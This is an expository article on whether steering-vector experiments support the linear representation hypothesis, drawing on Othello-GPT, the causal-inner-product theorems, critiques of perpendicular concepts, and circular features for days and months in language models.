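# Steering vectors as evidence for the linear representation hypothesis

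## Why was steering taken as evidence that concepts are directions?

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent concepts as directions in the space of their internal activations. If it is true, a language model might have one direction for positive sentiment and another for French text, and the further its activations lie along one of them, the more of that concept is present. In one of the most influential tests of the hypothesis, researchers add a fixed vector that points in a concept's supposed direction, called a steering vector, to a model's activations while it generates text. They then check whether the text changes as they intended. It often does, and many researchers count this as evidence for the hypothesis.

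A vector can change what a model writes, and a researcher can sometimes read a concept off the activations with a simple weighted sum. Both can be true of a model that does not itself represent the concept as one direction, so even together they don't prove that it does.

### Activations, probes and steering vectors

Most current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that process text token by token. A token is a word or a piece of one. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, each list has 1,600 entries, so each activation is a point in a 1,600-dimensional space. Each layer takes a running sum, called the residual stream, as input and adds its result to it. A vector that a researcher adds at one layer therefore stays in the sum that all later layers take as input, and the model predicts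 the next token from the final sum.

The simplest way to look for a concept in a model's activations is a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. Researchers train it on labelled examples, such as reviews marked positive or negative. The learned weights form a vector w, and the weighted sum w·x measures how far the activation x extends along w. If the probe predicts well, w is a candidate direction for the concept. Sparse autoencoders, which don't need labels, are separate networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) defines their goal as a one-to-one match between learned features and interpretable concepts.

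A probe only reads activations, whereas steering changes them:

x′ = x + αv

Here v is the steering vector and the number α sets its strength. A common recipe for v is the difference in means. The experimenter runs the model on prompts that show some property and on a contrasting set, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the averages:

v = (average x over prompts with the property) − (average x over prompts without it)

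Whatever the two sets have in common ought to cancel, leaving the contrast between them.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, reduced this method to a single pair of prompts and called the result activation addition. In one example, they ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", took the difference between the activations at a chosen layer, multiplied it by a coefficient, and added it to the residual stream while the model completed a new prompt. The model continued "I hate you because" with an insult without the vector and a declaration of love with it. When they added a vector for weddings to GPT-2-XL at the best layer, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without steering. Across a range of other topics, the gain in relevance was smaller, at 5 to 20%, with art as an exception.

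### The weak and strong forms

The idea that concepts are directions is older than the transformer. In 2013 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues studied word vectors, fixed lists of numbers that a network learns for each word in a vocabulary, and found that arithmetic on them could solve analogies: king − man + woman lands near queen. Rearranged, that is

queen − king ≈ woman − man

The same step leads from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen", as expected if gender were a direction in the space. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) credits Mikolov's group with introducing the linear representation hypothesis. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) cites the king and queen analogy as early evidence for it.

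Applying the idea to language models extended it, because a word vector is the same in every sentence, while a transformer's activation for the word "bank" depends on the text before it and may also carry information about tone, topic or truth. The design of these networks still gives a reason to expect directions. They consist largely of matrix multiplications, and a matrix multiplication can compute the coordinate along any direction in one step.

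In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) distinguishes two forms of the hypothesis. The weak form is that some features (concepts or properties that a network encodes) are approximately represented as directions, and the strong form is that all or the vast majority are. Braun also lists what being a direction could involve beyond correlation. The same direction should work in different contexts, a larger coordinate should mean more of the concept, and the directions of different concepts should be perpendicular, so that changing one doesn't change the others. Braun thinks the evidence for the weak form is abundant, but that the strong form is "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, in part because some features seem to need more than one dimension. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) also distinguish three technical senses of "linear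 representation".

### The argument from steering

Nanda spelled out the reasoning in a blog post that preceded the joint paper. According to Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, if a linear probe can find a feature then the model has already computed it, and if later parts of the network use that feature, then changing the coordinate along its direction should be enough to change the output. Written out as an argument for the hypothesis, this becomes:

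1. Suppose a model represents a concept as a direction v, so that the activation's coordinate along v records how far the concept is present.
2. Suppose later layers use that coordinate when they compute the output.
3. Then raising or lowering the coordinate should change the output in the way a change in the concept would.
4. Experimenters add αv, and the output does change in that way.
5. The hypothesis has passed a test it could have failed, so it gains support.

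The inference is not a proof. Step 5 is weaker evidence for the linear representation hypothesis if the edit was also likely to work on a model that encoded concepts in some other way.

The linear representation hypothesis can also be used to predict how the output should change as steering strength, α, grows. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) assumes that concepts are linear and derives a dose-response curve. If each unit of steering strength adds a constant amount to the log-odds of a behaviour (the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that it occurs and the probability that it does not), then the probability should follow an S-shaped curve as α grows. The measured behaviour fits this curve, with a nearly linear effect between strengths of −1 and 1 that tapers off beyond that range. This is better evidence than a few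 striking completions, though nonlinear codes could also produce an S-shaped response.

Steering looked like stronger evidence than probing because a probe establishes only a correlation. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) collects the reasons for distrusting a high probe score. An expressive probe can learn the task itself instead of reading off the model's answer. Probes can also reach high accuracy on some tasks even when the network's weights are random. Finally, the model may not use the information that a probe decodes. An edit that changes the output addresses this last problem, because changing a coordinate the model doesn't use would have no effect.

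Recent papers make this argument with varying confidence. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) says that empirical work "overwhelmingly supports" the hypothesis, and cites as evidence the causal effects that directions in activation space have on outputs. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) says only that the success of steering suggests a useful degree of linearity, possibly only approximate or local. It adds that the practical method needs only places in the network where adding something has predictable effects. This is a claim about behaviour, and it could hold even if the strong form of the hypothesis were false.

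### Othello-GPT

The most instructive test of this reasoning comes from a small network that plays the board game Othello. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move flips every opposing disc caught in a straight line between the new disc and another of that player's discs, so a single move can change the colour of discs far from the new one.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer with 512-dimensional activations, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. It had to predict the next legal move from a list of the previous ones. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, down from 93.29% before training. Memorisation could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li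 and colleagues retrained the network on data that left out every game starting with one of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty, to test whether the network represented the state of the board. Linear probes did poorly. Their error rates never fell below 20%, only slightly better than the 27 to 29% for the same probes on an untrained network. A non-linear probe, a small two-layer network, had an error rate as low as 1.7%.

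To find out whether Othello-GPT used this information, Li and colleagues edited it. They chose a tile, picked a new state for it, and adjusted the activation by gradient descent until the non-linear probe reported the altered board B′:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where L measures the mismatch between the probe's report and B′. They repeated the edit over five layers, because a change at one layer alone leaves later layers reading older, unedited information. To score an edit they counted the legal moves on the altered board, took the same number of top predictions from the model, and added up the illegal moves included and the legal ones missed. Without an edit the average was 2.68 errors per case. With it, the average was 0.12. The method worked even on boards that no legal sequence of moves can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation mattered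 causally and that it appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

This result was hard to reconcile with the linear representation hypothesis, because a linear probe could not read the concept but interventions through a non-linear probe had succeeded. Nanda took it as moderate evidence for a non-linear code. According to Nanda, two other researchers had made opposite predictions. Chris Olah expected the non-linear probe to be doing computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the paper, thought the code was truly non-linear.

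Nanda noticed that some of Othello-GPT's neurons fired on every other move, and that one in layer 5 seemed to respond to "D1 white and E2 black" on odd moves and to the reverse on even moves. In both cases, D1 holds the opponent's disc and E2 holds a disc of the player about to move. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both sides, and the rules are the same for each once the colours are swapped. This led Nanda to find that the model stores whether a disc is "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, and that a linear probe can read this almost perfectly.

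A little algebra explains why a linear probe for colour must fail on such a code. Let o be +1 if a tile holds the mover's disc and −1 if it holds the opponent's. Let t be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when o and t have the same sign and white when they differ, so colour is the product o·t, which logicians call an exclusive-or. Suppose the activation stores both o and t as directions. For an occupied tile a linear probe can then compute only a score of the form

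ao + kt + b

with fixed weights a, k and b. To label black discs correctly the score must be positive when o and t are both +1 and when both are −1. Adding those two conditions gives 2b > 0. To label white discs correctly it must be negative in the two mixed cases, and adding those gives 2b < 0. No choice of weights satisfies both. A small non-linear network can compute the product without trouble, and Nanda suspected that Li's probe had learned to do just that.

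Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then measured the difference systematically. The best accuracy at any layer was 75.0% for a linear probe on black/white/empty, 98.7% for a non-linear probe on the same labels, and 99.6% for a linear probe on mine/yours/empty. (Li's linear probes had done a few points better than 75%, but the pattern is the same.)

For the intervention, Nanda and colleagues replaced gradient descent with plain steering. To turn one of the opponent's discs into one of the mover's, they added the probe's "mine" vector for that tile to the residual stream. To erase a disc they added the "empty" vector. Over 1,000 test cases the average number of errors was:

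| Edit | Flipping a tile | Erasing a tile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.723 | 2.73 |
| Gradient descent through the non-linear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding a vector | 0.10 | 0.02 |

They added the vector at every layer. When they varied the number of layers, the model changed its predictions only if they intervened on enough of them. They suggest that information from earlier layers may persist in the residual stream, or that the network may partly correct for an edit. In the blog post, Nanda had made single-layer edits work in a few case studies, with some adjustment of layer and strength, and called them the weakest part of the investigation. The headline results are therefore evidence that repeated edits along matching directions can control the model's predictions, which is slightly weaker than evidence that a single edit at one layer can change the board state the model represents.

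Another doubt was that the network might hold a second copy of the board elsewhere. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports a test of this that deleted the probe's directions from the activations after layer 5 and trained a new linear probe on the remainder. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing among three states, so there was no second linear copy at that layer.

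### Why successful edits did not settle the question

Supporters of the hypothesis can fairly count Othello-GPT as a success, because the hypothesis led them to expect a simpler linear feature underneath an apparently non-linear one, and they found it. But the table also shows a weakness in the argument from steering. Edits through the non-linear probe worked first, and they flipped tiles about as well as vector addition did. Anyone who inferred the form of the representation from the success of the edit would have concluded in 2022 that it was non-linear and in 2023 that it was linear, even though the network was the same. The conclusion changed because researchers looked for a different feature, using a probe too simple to compute that feature itself.

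The algebra above may explain why the original edits worked. In any single position the player to move is fixed, so t is constant, and colour and ownership are the same variable up to a sign. Using the non-linear probe to push a tile from black to white therefore also pushes it from "mine" to "yours" or the reverse. Gradient descent could follow the direction the model uses even though the experimenters wrongly described it in terms of colour.

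How far this generalises depends on what counts as a feature. Wattenberg contributed an analogy to the 2023 paper in which a network computes the gravitational force between two objects, and one neuron's value is the square of the distance between them. This neuron can be described as a non-linear representation of distance or as a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. Similarly, Othello-GPT represents ownership linearly and colour non-linearly, and both descriptions are correct. The risk is that defenders of the hypothesis could answer any failed linear probe by saying that the experimenter picked the wrong feature. In the Othello case they identified the right feature and tested it, and their defence would be much weaker if they had not.

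Even the linear account of Othello-GPT may be incomplete. The standard probes use a separate direction for each of three states on each of 64 tiles, or 192 in total. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, showed that these directions share parts. They trained a factored probe, which learns one vector for each tile, one for each state, and a rule for combining the two. It reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% of the parameters of the separate probes, and the original directions could nearly be recovered from it. About 60% of the nearest neighbours of each tile's vector belonged to adjacent tiles on the board. Edits based on the factored probe and edits based on the 192 directions both brought errors close to zero, so the interventions again did not show which description better matches how the model encodes the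 board. Lee and colleagues suggest that directions may be projections of a richer structure, but they do not claim that the model itself stores the board in factored form.

Nanda called the Othello result "moderate evidence" that models in general learn linear representations, but warned that extending it to language models was speculative. Othello has a small set of moves and a single correct board state at each turn, and the network was probably larger than the task required. The network's board representation also doesn't explain all of its play. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the network often settles on legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable, which suggests that it uses shortcuts that bypass the board. Editing the board representation in those late positions still worked, reducing the average number of errors from 1.988 to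 0.112. Successful edits therefore showed that the network uses its board representation, but didn't rule out other mechanisms.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of synthetic games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard then looked for linear maps from one model's activations to another's and found similarities of roughly 70 to 97%, depending on the pair. This strengthens the case that such models learn the layout of the board. But the mapping compares whole activation spaces, so two models could match closely even if neither represents the owner of a tile as a direction.

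## What do Park, Choe and Veitch prove about steering?

Researchers found by experiment that the directions that worked for reading the board in Othello-GPT also worked for changing it. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) proved how reading and changing are connected at the last step of a language model, where it turns an activation into word probabilities. Their theorems show that if a concept is a direction in one sense, it is also a direction in others. Researchers often cite the theorems in support of the linear representation hypothesis, but they don't prove that any concept is a direction. In a talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch recalled having "quickly abandoned trying to decide whether or not it was true" and asking instead what the hypothesis means.

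### Three meanings of "linear representation"

Park, Choe and Veitch found at least three meanings of "linear representation" in use. In the subspace sense, changing a concept always moves the representation in the same direction, as in the king and queen analogy. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can predict the concept, as with disc ownership in Othello-GPT. In the intervention sense, adding a vector changes the concept without changing any others. A vector that switched the output from English to French and also made it ruder would fail this test.

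To compare these meanings, Park, Choe and Veitch defined a concept as any factor that can change in the output while everything else stays the same. They specified each concept by pairs of words that differ only in that factor. The concept male⇒female, for example, has the pairs (man, woman) and (king, queen). Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Sex and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word can't be translated into both languages at once. This definition of a concept assumes that its value can be read from a single output word, which suits grammar and translation better than honesty or politeness.

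The theory involves two sets of vectors. After reading a context x, the model has a final activation λ(x). It also stores an unembedding vector γ(y) for every word y that it can output. The probability of y as the next word is proportional to

exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

The model divides these values by their sum so that the probabilities add up to 1, an operation called the softmax. In the ratio of two words' probabilities that sum cancels, which leaves

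log [P(a | x) / P(b | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(a) − γ(b))

Most of what follows comes from this equation.

### From word pairs to probes and steering vectors

Suppose that the word pairs for a concept W all differ by positive multiples of one vector, γ̄_W. For the pair "king" and "queen", γ(queen) − γ(king) = αγ̄_W for some positive number α. Putting this into the equation above gives Theorem 2.2:

log-odds of "queen" over "king" = α λ(x)·γ̄_W

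The number α can vary, but the direction is the same for all pairs. A direction shared by word pairs is therefore a linear probe for the concept, without any training. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe trained to detect French might also pick up gender, but γ̄_W would not.

Theorem 2.5 concerns steering. Let λ̄_W be the direction in which the final activation moves when the context changes only the probability of W, as between "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Park, Choe and Veitch show that this vector must satisfy

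λ̄_W·γ̄_W > 0 and λ̄_W·γ̄_Z = 0

for every concept Z that is causally separable from W. Adding cλ̄_W to the activation therefore raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" in proportion to c, and leaves the log-odds for Z exactly as they were.

The probe γ̄_W and the steering vector λ̄_W need not point the same way. Take a model with two-dimensional activations, in which

γ(queen) − γ(king) = (2, 0)
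γ(King) − γ(king) = (1, 1)

To steer towards "queen", adding c(1, −1) is better than adding the word difference itself, c(2, 0). The vector c(1, −1) is at 45 degrees to the probe, and adding it raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 2c and changes those of "King" over "king" by c(1 − 1) = 0. Adding c(2, 0) raises the first by 4c, but it also raises the second by 2c, so the model becomes more likely to capitalise.

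### The causal inner product

The vector (1, −1) is easy to spot in two dimensions. In thousands of dimensions, we would like to find such a vector from the angles between concepts, but training doesn't fix those angles. If we multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A, and every final activation by the inverse of A's transpose, the angles between word differences can change, but each dot product λ·γ stays the same. The model therefore makes the same predictions, and the training objective has the same value for both versions.

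Parallel lines, however, remain parallel under this transformation. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved a more general result about models that assign the same probabilities to every next word. Under suitable conditions, if one of these models has a given linear property, such as parallel word differences, then all of them do.

Park, Choe and Veitch therefore chose a measure of angle on principle. Under their causal inner product, causally separable concepts are perpendicular. It has the form u·Mv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every non-zero vector a positive length. The same matrix turns probes into steering vectors:

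λ̄_W = Mγ̄_W

up to a positive scale. This works because requiring γ̄_W and γ̄_Z to be perpendicular under M is the same as requiring Mγ̄_W to have no effect on Z.

To estimate M, they assumed that if one picks a word at random from the vocabulary, its value for one concept says nothing about its value for a separable concept. Learning that the word is French, for instance, tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption still leaves one free number per dimension. They set all of these to 1, while acknowledging that they had no principle for doing so, and obtained

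M = Cov(γ)⁻¹

the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors.

In the small example, the whole vocabulary is "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (2, 0), "King" at (1, 1) and "Queen" at (3, 1). The covariance matrix has rows (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5). Multiplying the inverse by the word difference (2, 0) gives (2, −2), the direction that changed gender without changing capitalisation.

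### The experiments on LLaMA-2

Park, Choe and Veitch tested the theory on Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096-dimensional activations. They used 27 concepts, such as country⇒capital and English⇒French, each with 4 to 63 word pairs. For each pair, they averaged the vector differences of the concept's other pairs and checked whether the remaining pair's difference pointed the same way. For 26 concepts, the pairs aligned much better than random word pairs did. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats".

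Most concepts were also nearly perpendicular to one another under the estimated causal inner product. Those that overlapped were generally related, such as pairs of verb forms or language pairs that overlapped with other language pairs. The ordinary dot product also did surprisingly well on LLaMA-2, although it gave frequent⇒infrequent a large overlap with many unrelated concepts. On Google's Gemma-2B, angles under the causal inner product still reflected meaning, but angles under the ordinary dot product did not.

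To test the measurement sense, Park, Choe and Veitch took the French⇒Spanish direction from word pairs and computed its dot product with LLaMA-2's activations on passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia. The French⇒Spanish direction separated the two languages, but the male⇒female direction did not. The dot product is proportional to the average log-odds of the Spanish words over their French translations, according to the log-odds equation. So a model that assigns higher probability to Spanish words in Spanish text and to French words in French text would probably pass this test even if the word pairs had no direction in common.

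Park, Choe and Veitch tested steering on 15 sentence openings after which LLaMA-2's most likely next word was "king". Adding the male⇒female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and left those of "King" over "king" roughly unchanged. Adding the French⇒Spanish vector changed neither by much. After "Long live the", both "Queen" and "queen" overtook "king" at a strength of 0.1, and "queen" came first from 0.2 onwards. At 0.4, "king" was no longer among the top five. Other openings gave less clear results. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely word at 0.4 was "woman", with "queen" second.

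### What the softmax guarantees

Some of these results were bound to occur. If one adds any vector v to the final activation at strength c, the log-odds of word a over word b change by

c v·(γ(a) − γ(b))

The context x does not appear in this expression, so the log-odds change linearly with c, with the same slope for every prompt. This would also be true of a random vector or an untrained network. One can calculate the slope from the stored unembedding vectors without running the model, so the steady rise of "queen" over "king" across all 15 openings is not evidence about how LLaMA-2 represents gender.

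The empirical findings about those vectors are that many word pairs share a direction, so a vector built from some pairs also works on others, and that moving along the corrected direction has little effect on the log-odds for other concepts. Either could have been false, and the first was false for thing⇒part. But both findings concern the words that the model can output, so they don't show whether earlier layers represent gender as a single direction while computing the output.

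Park, Choe and Veitch say that they do not address the activations of intermediate layers, where researchers do most steering. A vector added there goes through further non-linear computation before it meets the unembedding vectors, so the equation no longer applies. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) warn against using the theorems to justify claims about these layers. They also note an unexplained mismatch between the theory, which covers the last layer, and experiments, in which probing and steering usually work best in the middle layers. In one study of six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, the best layer was the 15th of 28.

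### Are perpendicular concepts meaningful?

Word pairs suit concepts with natural opposites, but "animal" has none. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to concepts like this. They proved that if a perfect direction for "animal" exists, every animal word has the same dot product with it. This gives the concept a length as well as a direction, so one can add and subtract concept vectors. The set of mammal, bird, reptile and fish forms a shape with one corner for each member. Steering towards "animal" should not favour birds over mammals, so the vector for "animal" must be perpendicular to the difference between those for "bird" and "mammal".

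They tested this on 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. In Gemma-2B, steering from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by an average of 5.13. The log-odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by only −0.06 on average, but with a standard deviation of 1.22. The odds for individual word pairs therefore often changed by a factor of two or three, but these changes cancelled out in the average.

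Critics replied that perpendicular concepts are easy to find. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* repeated the analysis on made-up categories of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and found the same pattern. Joy and sadness were also perpendicular, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions. A later LessWrong post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found the same geometry in random, untrained unembedding vectors after the same transformation. The critics called the results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces" in the version for the ICLR blog track. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n in size, or about 0.016 for LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions.

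Park and colleagues responded with new controls. When they replaced a concept's true parent in the hierarchy with a random concept, the vectors were no longer perpendicular. Lee, Canby and colleagues object that this shows little, because if a child vector u and a random vector r are nearly perpendicular, then (u − r)·r is close to −|r|², which is far from zero whatever concepts the vectors represent.

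In a better control, the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, so that the vectors no longer matched the words' meanings. At first the shuffled concepts were still perpendicular in the predicted way, because every mammal word is also an animal word and this overlap alone produces the effect. The researchers then broke the overlap by estimating each concept from its own random 70% of words. Only the real vectors remained perpendicular, which is good evidence that some of the hierarchical structure reflects meaning. They also argued that there is no reason to expect joy and sadness to have opposite vectors, because some contexts make both words more likely.

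The objection also weakens part of the original LLaMA-2 evidence. Steering with one concept's vector changes another concept in proportion to the causal inner product between them. The log-odds of "King" over "king" staying flat when another concept is steered is therefore the same finding as the concepts being nearly perpendicular. Much of that finding could be chance, since random directions in 4,096 dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular. The evidence for shared directions is much stronger, because chance would not make left-out word pairs line up with the rest.

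### Why training might produce shared directions

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for these shared directions. In its simplified model of language, each word corresponds to a list of yes-or-no concepts, and a context determines some of them but not others. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word refers to a royal, but not that person's sex.

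They identify two ways linearity can arise. If a model learns that the log-odds of a concept are the same whatever the other concepts are, the vector differences between word pairs for that concept must be parallel, at least within the part of the space that these log-odds determine. Linearity can also arise without this condition. When a context rules out one value of a concept, training keeps pushing the scores of the two words in a pair further apart. This amounts to a classification problem, and gradient descent is known to converge to the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin. The problem is the same for every word pair for the concept, so all the pairs end up with the same direction.

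The proof of the second route covers only a simplified part of training, but in simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97. Jiang and colleagues also compared translated sentences in LLaMA-2 with the word-pair directions. Matching concepts aligned better than mismatched ones, but far less closely than in the simulations. The researchers suggest that abstract concepts may not always be one-dimensional. Their account makes shared directions among output words less surprising, but it also covers only the final layer.

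### From log-odds to probabilities

A vector can leave the log-odds of "King" over "king" unchanged while both words lose probability to unrelated words. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) raise this problem with the earlier work in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* and propose a different way to steer. They argue that adding a probe directly to an activation confuses two types of object, because a probe is a rule for measuring activations, not a displacement between them. Adding (2, 0) in the small example is an instance of this mistake.

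Their alternative, dual steering, adds the probe to the average unembedding vector, weighted by the model's current word probabilities. To find the matching change in the activation, they take small steps Δλ that solve

Cov(γ | λ) Δλ = εβ

where β is the probe and ε is a small number. The 2024 recipe also used an inverse covariance matrix, but it gave every word in the vocabulary equal weight. Here the weights are the model's current probabilities, so the direction depends on the context and changes as steering proceeds. The path through activation space is usually curved, even though the probe is linear.

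Park, Nief and colleagues proved that dual steering finds the activation whose word probabilities diverge least from the original ones, among all activations with a given probe reading. If the concept also separates cleanly from everything else in the output, dual steering minimises unintended changes to other concepts. The guarantee depends on a probe that stays accurate everywhere, which they call "a stringent requirement".

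They compared dual steering with adding the probe directly, using the final activations of Gemma-3-4B and an image-text model. Both methods produced the intended concept, but dual steering changed other outputs less. For example, when they steered from "maintain" to "maintains", direct addition gave substantial probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way, while dual steering moved probability straight to words such as "maintains" and "operates". Direct addition did better when the vector was a difference in means between activations. For several concepts, it then avoided most of the shift in probability to unrelated words, although it could still change how those words ranked.

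## Do circular features refute the hypothesis?

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that several language models arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, with Sunday leading back to Monday. A circle takes two dimensions. One dimension is enough for gender and capitalisation, which Park, Choe and Veitch used as examples, because each has only two values. If "day of the week" counts as one concept, the circle contradicts the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. It is weaker evidence against a broader idea of linearity, and later experiments cast doubt on whether the models use the circle as a continuous ring.

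### When does a feature need two dimensions?

Anyone can plot two unrelated features against each other, so a two-dimensional picture doesn't prove that a feature is two-dimensional. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b that meet one of two conditions. The first is that the parts are statistically independent:

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

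A multi-dimensional feature can be split if its parts are independent, like the latitude and longitude of a place, or if they never occur together, as in a code that gives each breed of dog its own axis. A feature that can't be split in either way is called an irreducible multi-dimensional feature.

A circle is irreducible. If a point on the unit circle has a first coordinate of 1, its second must be 0, so the coordinates aren't independent, and rotating the circle doesn't make them so. They aren't mutually exclusive either, because both are nonzero at most points.

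Real activations are noisy, so the researchers replaced the yes-or-no definition with two scores. The separability score is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other across all rotations. The mixture score is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band along some line. An irreducible feature should score high on separability and low on mixture.

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for irreducible features, such as circles. Training penalises an autoencoder for using many dictionary vectors at once. Two vectors could cover a circle, but almost every point would need both, so the autoencoder does better with many vectors spread around the circle, each similar to its neighbours. They therefore grouped similar vectors, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked for irreducible shapes.

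In GPT-2-small they made 1,000 groups and found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two scores combined. In Mistral 7B they inspected about 2,000 groups and found circles for days and months, but nothing else that was clearly irreducible. They don't know whether their method missed other examples, whether most lie in more than two dimensions, or whether few exist. A few circles are enough to refute the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but they don't show how common the exceptions are.

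### Why no vector means "one day later"

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). Tuesday is a seventh of a turn further on, at (0.623, 0.782), so the vector from Monday to Tuesday is

(0.623, 0.782) − (1, 0) = (−0.377, 0.782)

Thursday is at (−0.901, 0.434). If the vector meant "one day later", adding it to Thursday would give Friday, at (−0.901, −0.434). Instead it gives

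(−0.901, 0.434) + (−0.377, 0.782) = (−1.278, 1.216)

This point is 1.76 from the centre, far outside the circle. Its angle is between those of Wednesday and Thursday, so the vector has moved Thursday slightly backwards in the week.

The correct step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.868), which points almost the opposite way. The seven one-day steps go all the way round the circle, so they add up to zero, and a difference in means for "one day later" averaged over all seven days would be the zero vector. A rotation by a seventh of a turn, however, moves every day forward by one.

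Steering does work for a single pair of days, though. Adding (−0.377, 0.782) to Monday's vector gives exactly Tuesday's, so an experimenter who checked only that edit couldn't tell whether the days lie on a line or a circle. A linear probe wouldn't distinguish the two either. The dot product with Tuesday's vector is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and less for the other days, so a probe with a threshold of 0.8 identifies Tuesday without error. Steering and probing both succeed even though no single direction represents the day of the week.

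### Do models calculate with the circle?

To find out whether models use their circles, Engels and colleagues gave them calendar problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The models solved the following numbers of problems:

| Model | Weekdays (out of 49) | Months (out of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

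Random guessing would get about 7 of the day problems and 12 of the month problems right. GPT-2 does no better, even though it represents both the days and the months as circles, so a model can have a circular feature without being able to use it for arithmetic.

In the two larger models, the researchers edited the activation at the word for the starting day or month. They trained a linear probe to find the activation's position on the circle, moved it to the point for another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The effect faded at around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day to the end of the prompt. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the results suggested that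 the angle encodes the day.

This result is better evidence than a successful steering vector usually provides. Adding a vector leaves all the other information in the activation. This edit erased whatever else distinguished one prompt's activation from another's, and two coordinates were still enough for the later layers to identify the starting day.

Engels and colleagues described the circles as the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a more limited role for them in Llama 3.1 8B. To work out six months after August, this model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. Most of the addition happens in 28 neurons in layer 18. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as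 it answers ordinary month questions. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem often produced 14 and sometimes 114. A circle for the answer didn't reliably appear at the end of the prompt until layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the sum.

The two findings are compatible. The model can use the circle to represent the starting day, then calculate the answer without moving around that circle. Feucht and colleagues found that the addition uses other circles, with periods such as 5 and 10, so the calculation still doesn't reduce to single directions. On a circle with period 10, 4 and 14 share a point. They studied only addition in one model, so other models may solve the same problems differently.

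### Linear but not one-dimensional

The paper by Engels and colleagues was first titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. Chris Olah responded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that earlier statements of the hypothesis, including his own group's, had mixed up two claims. One is that every feature is one-dimensional. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, meaning that a model combines them by adding their vectors and that scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity but not its meaning.

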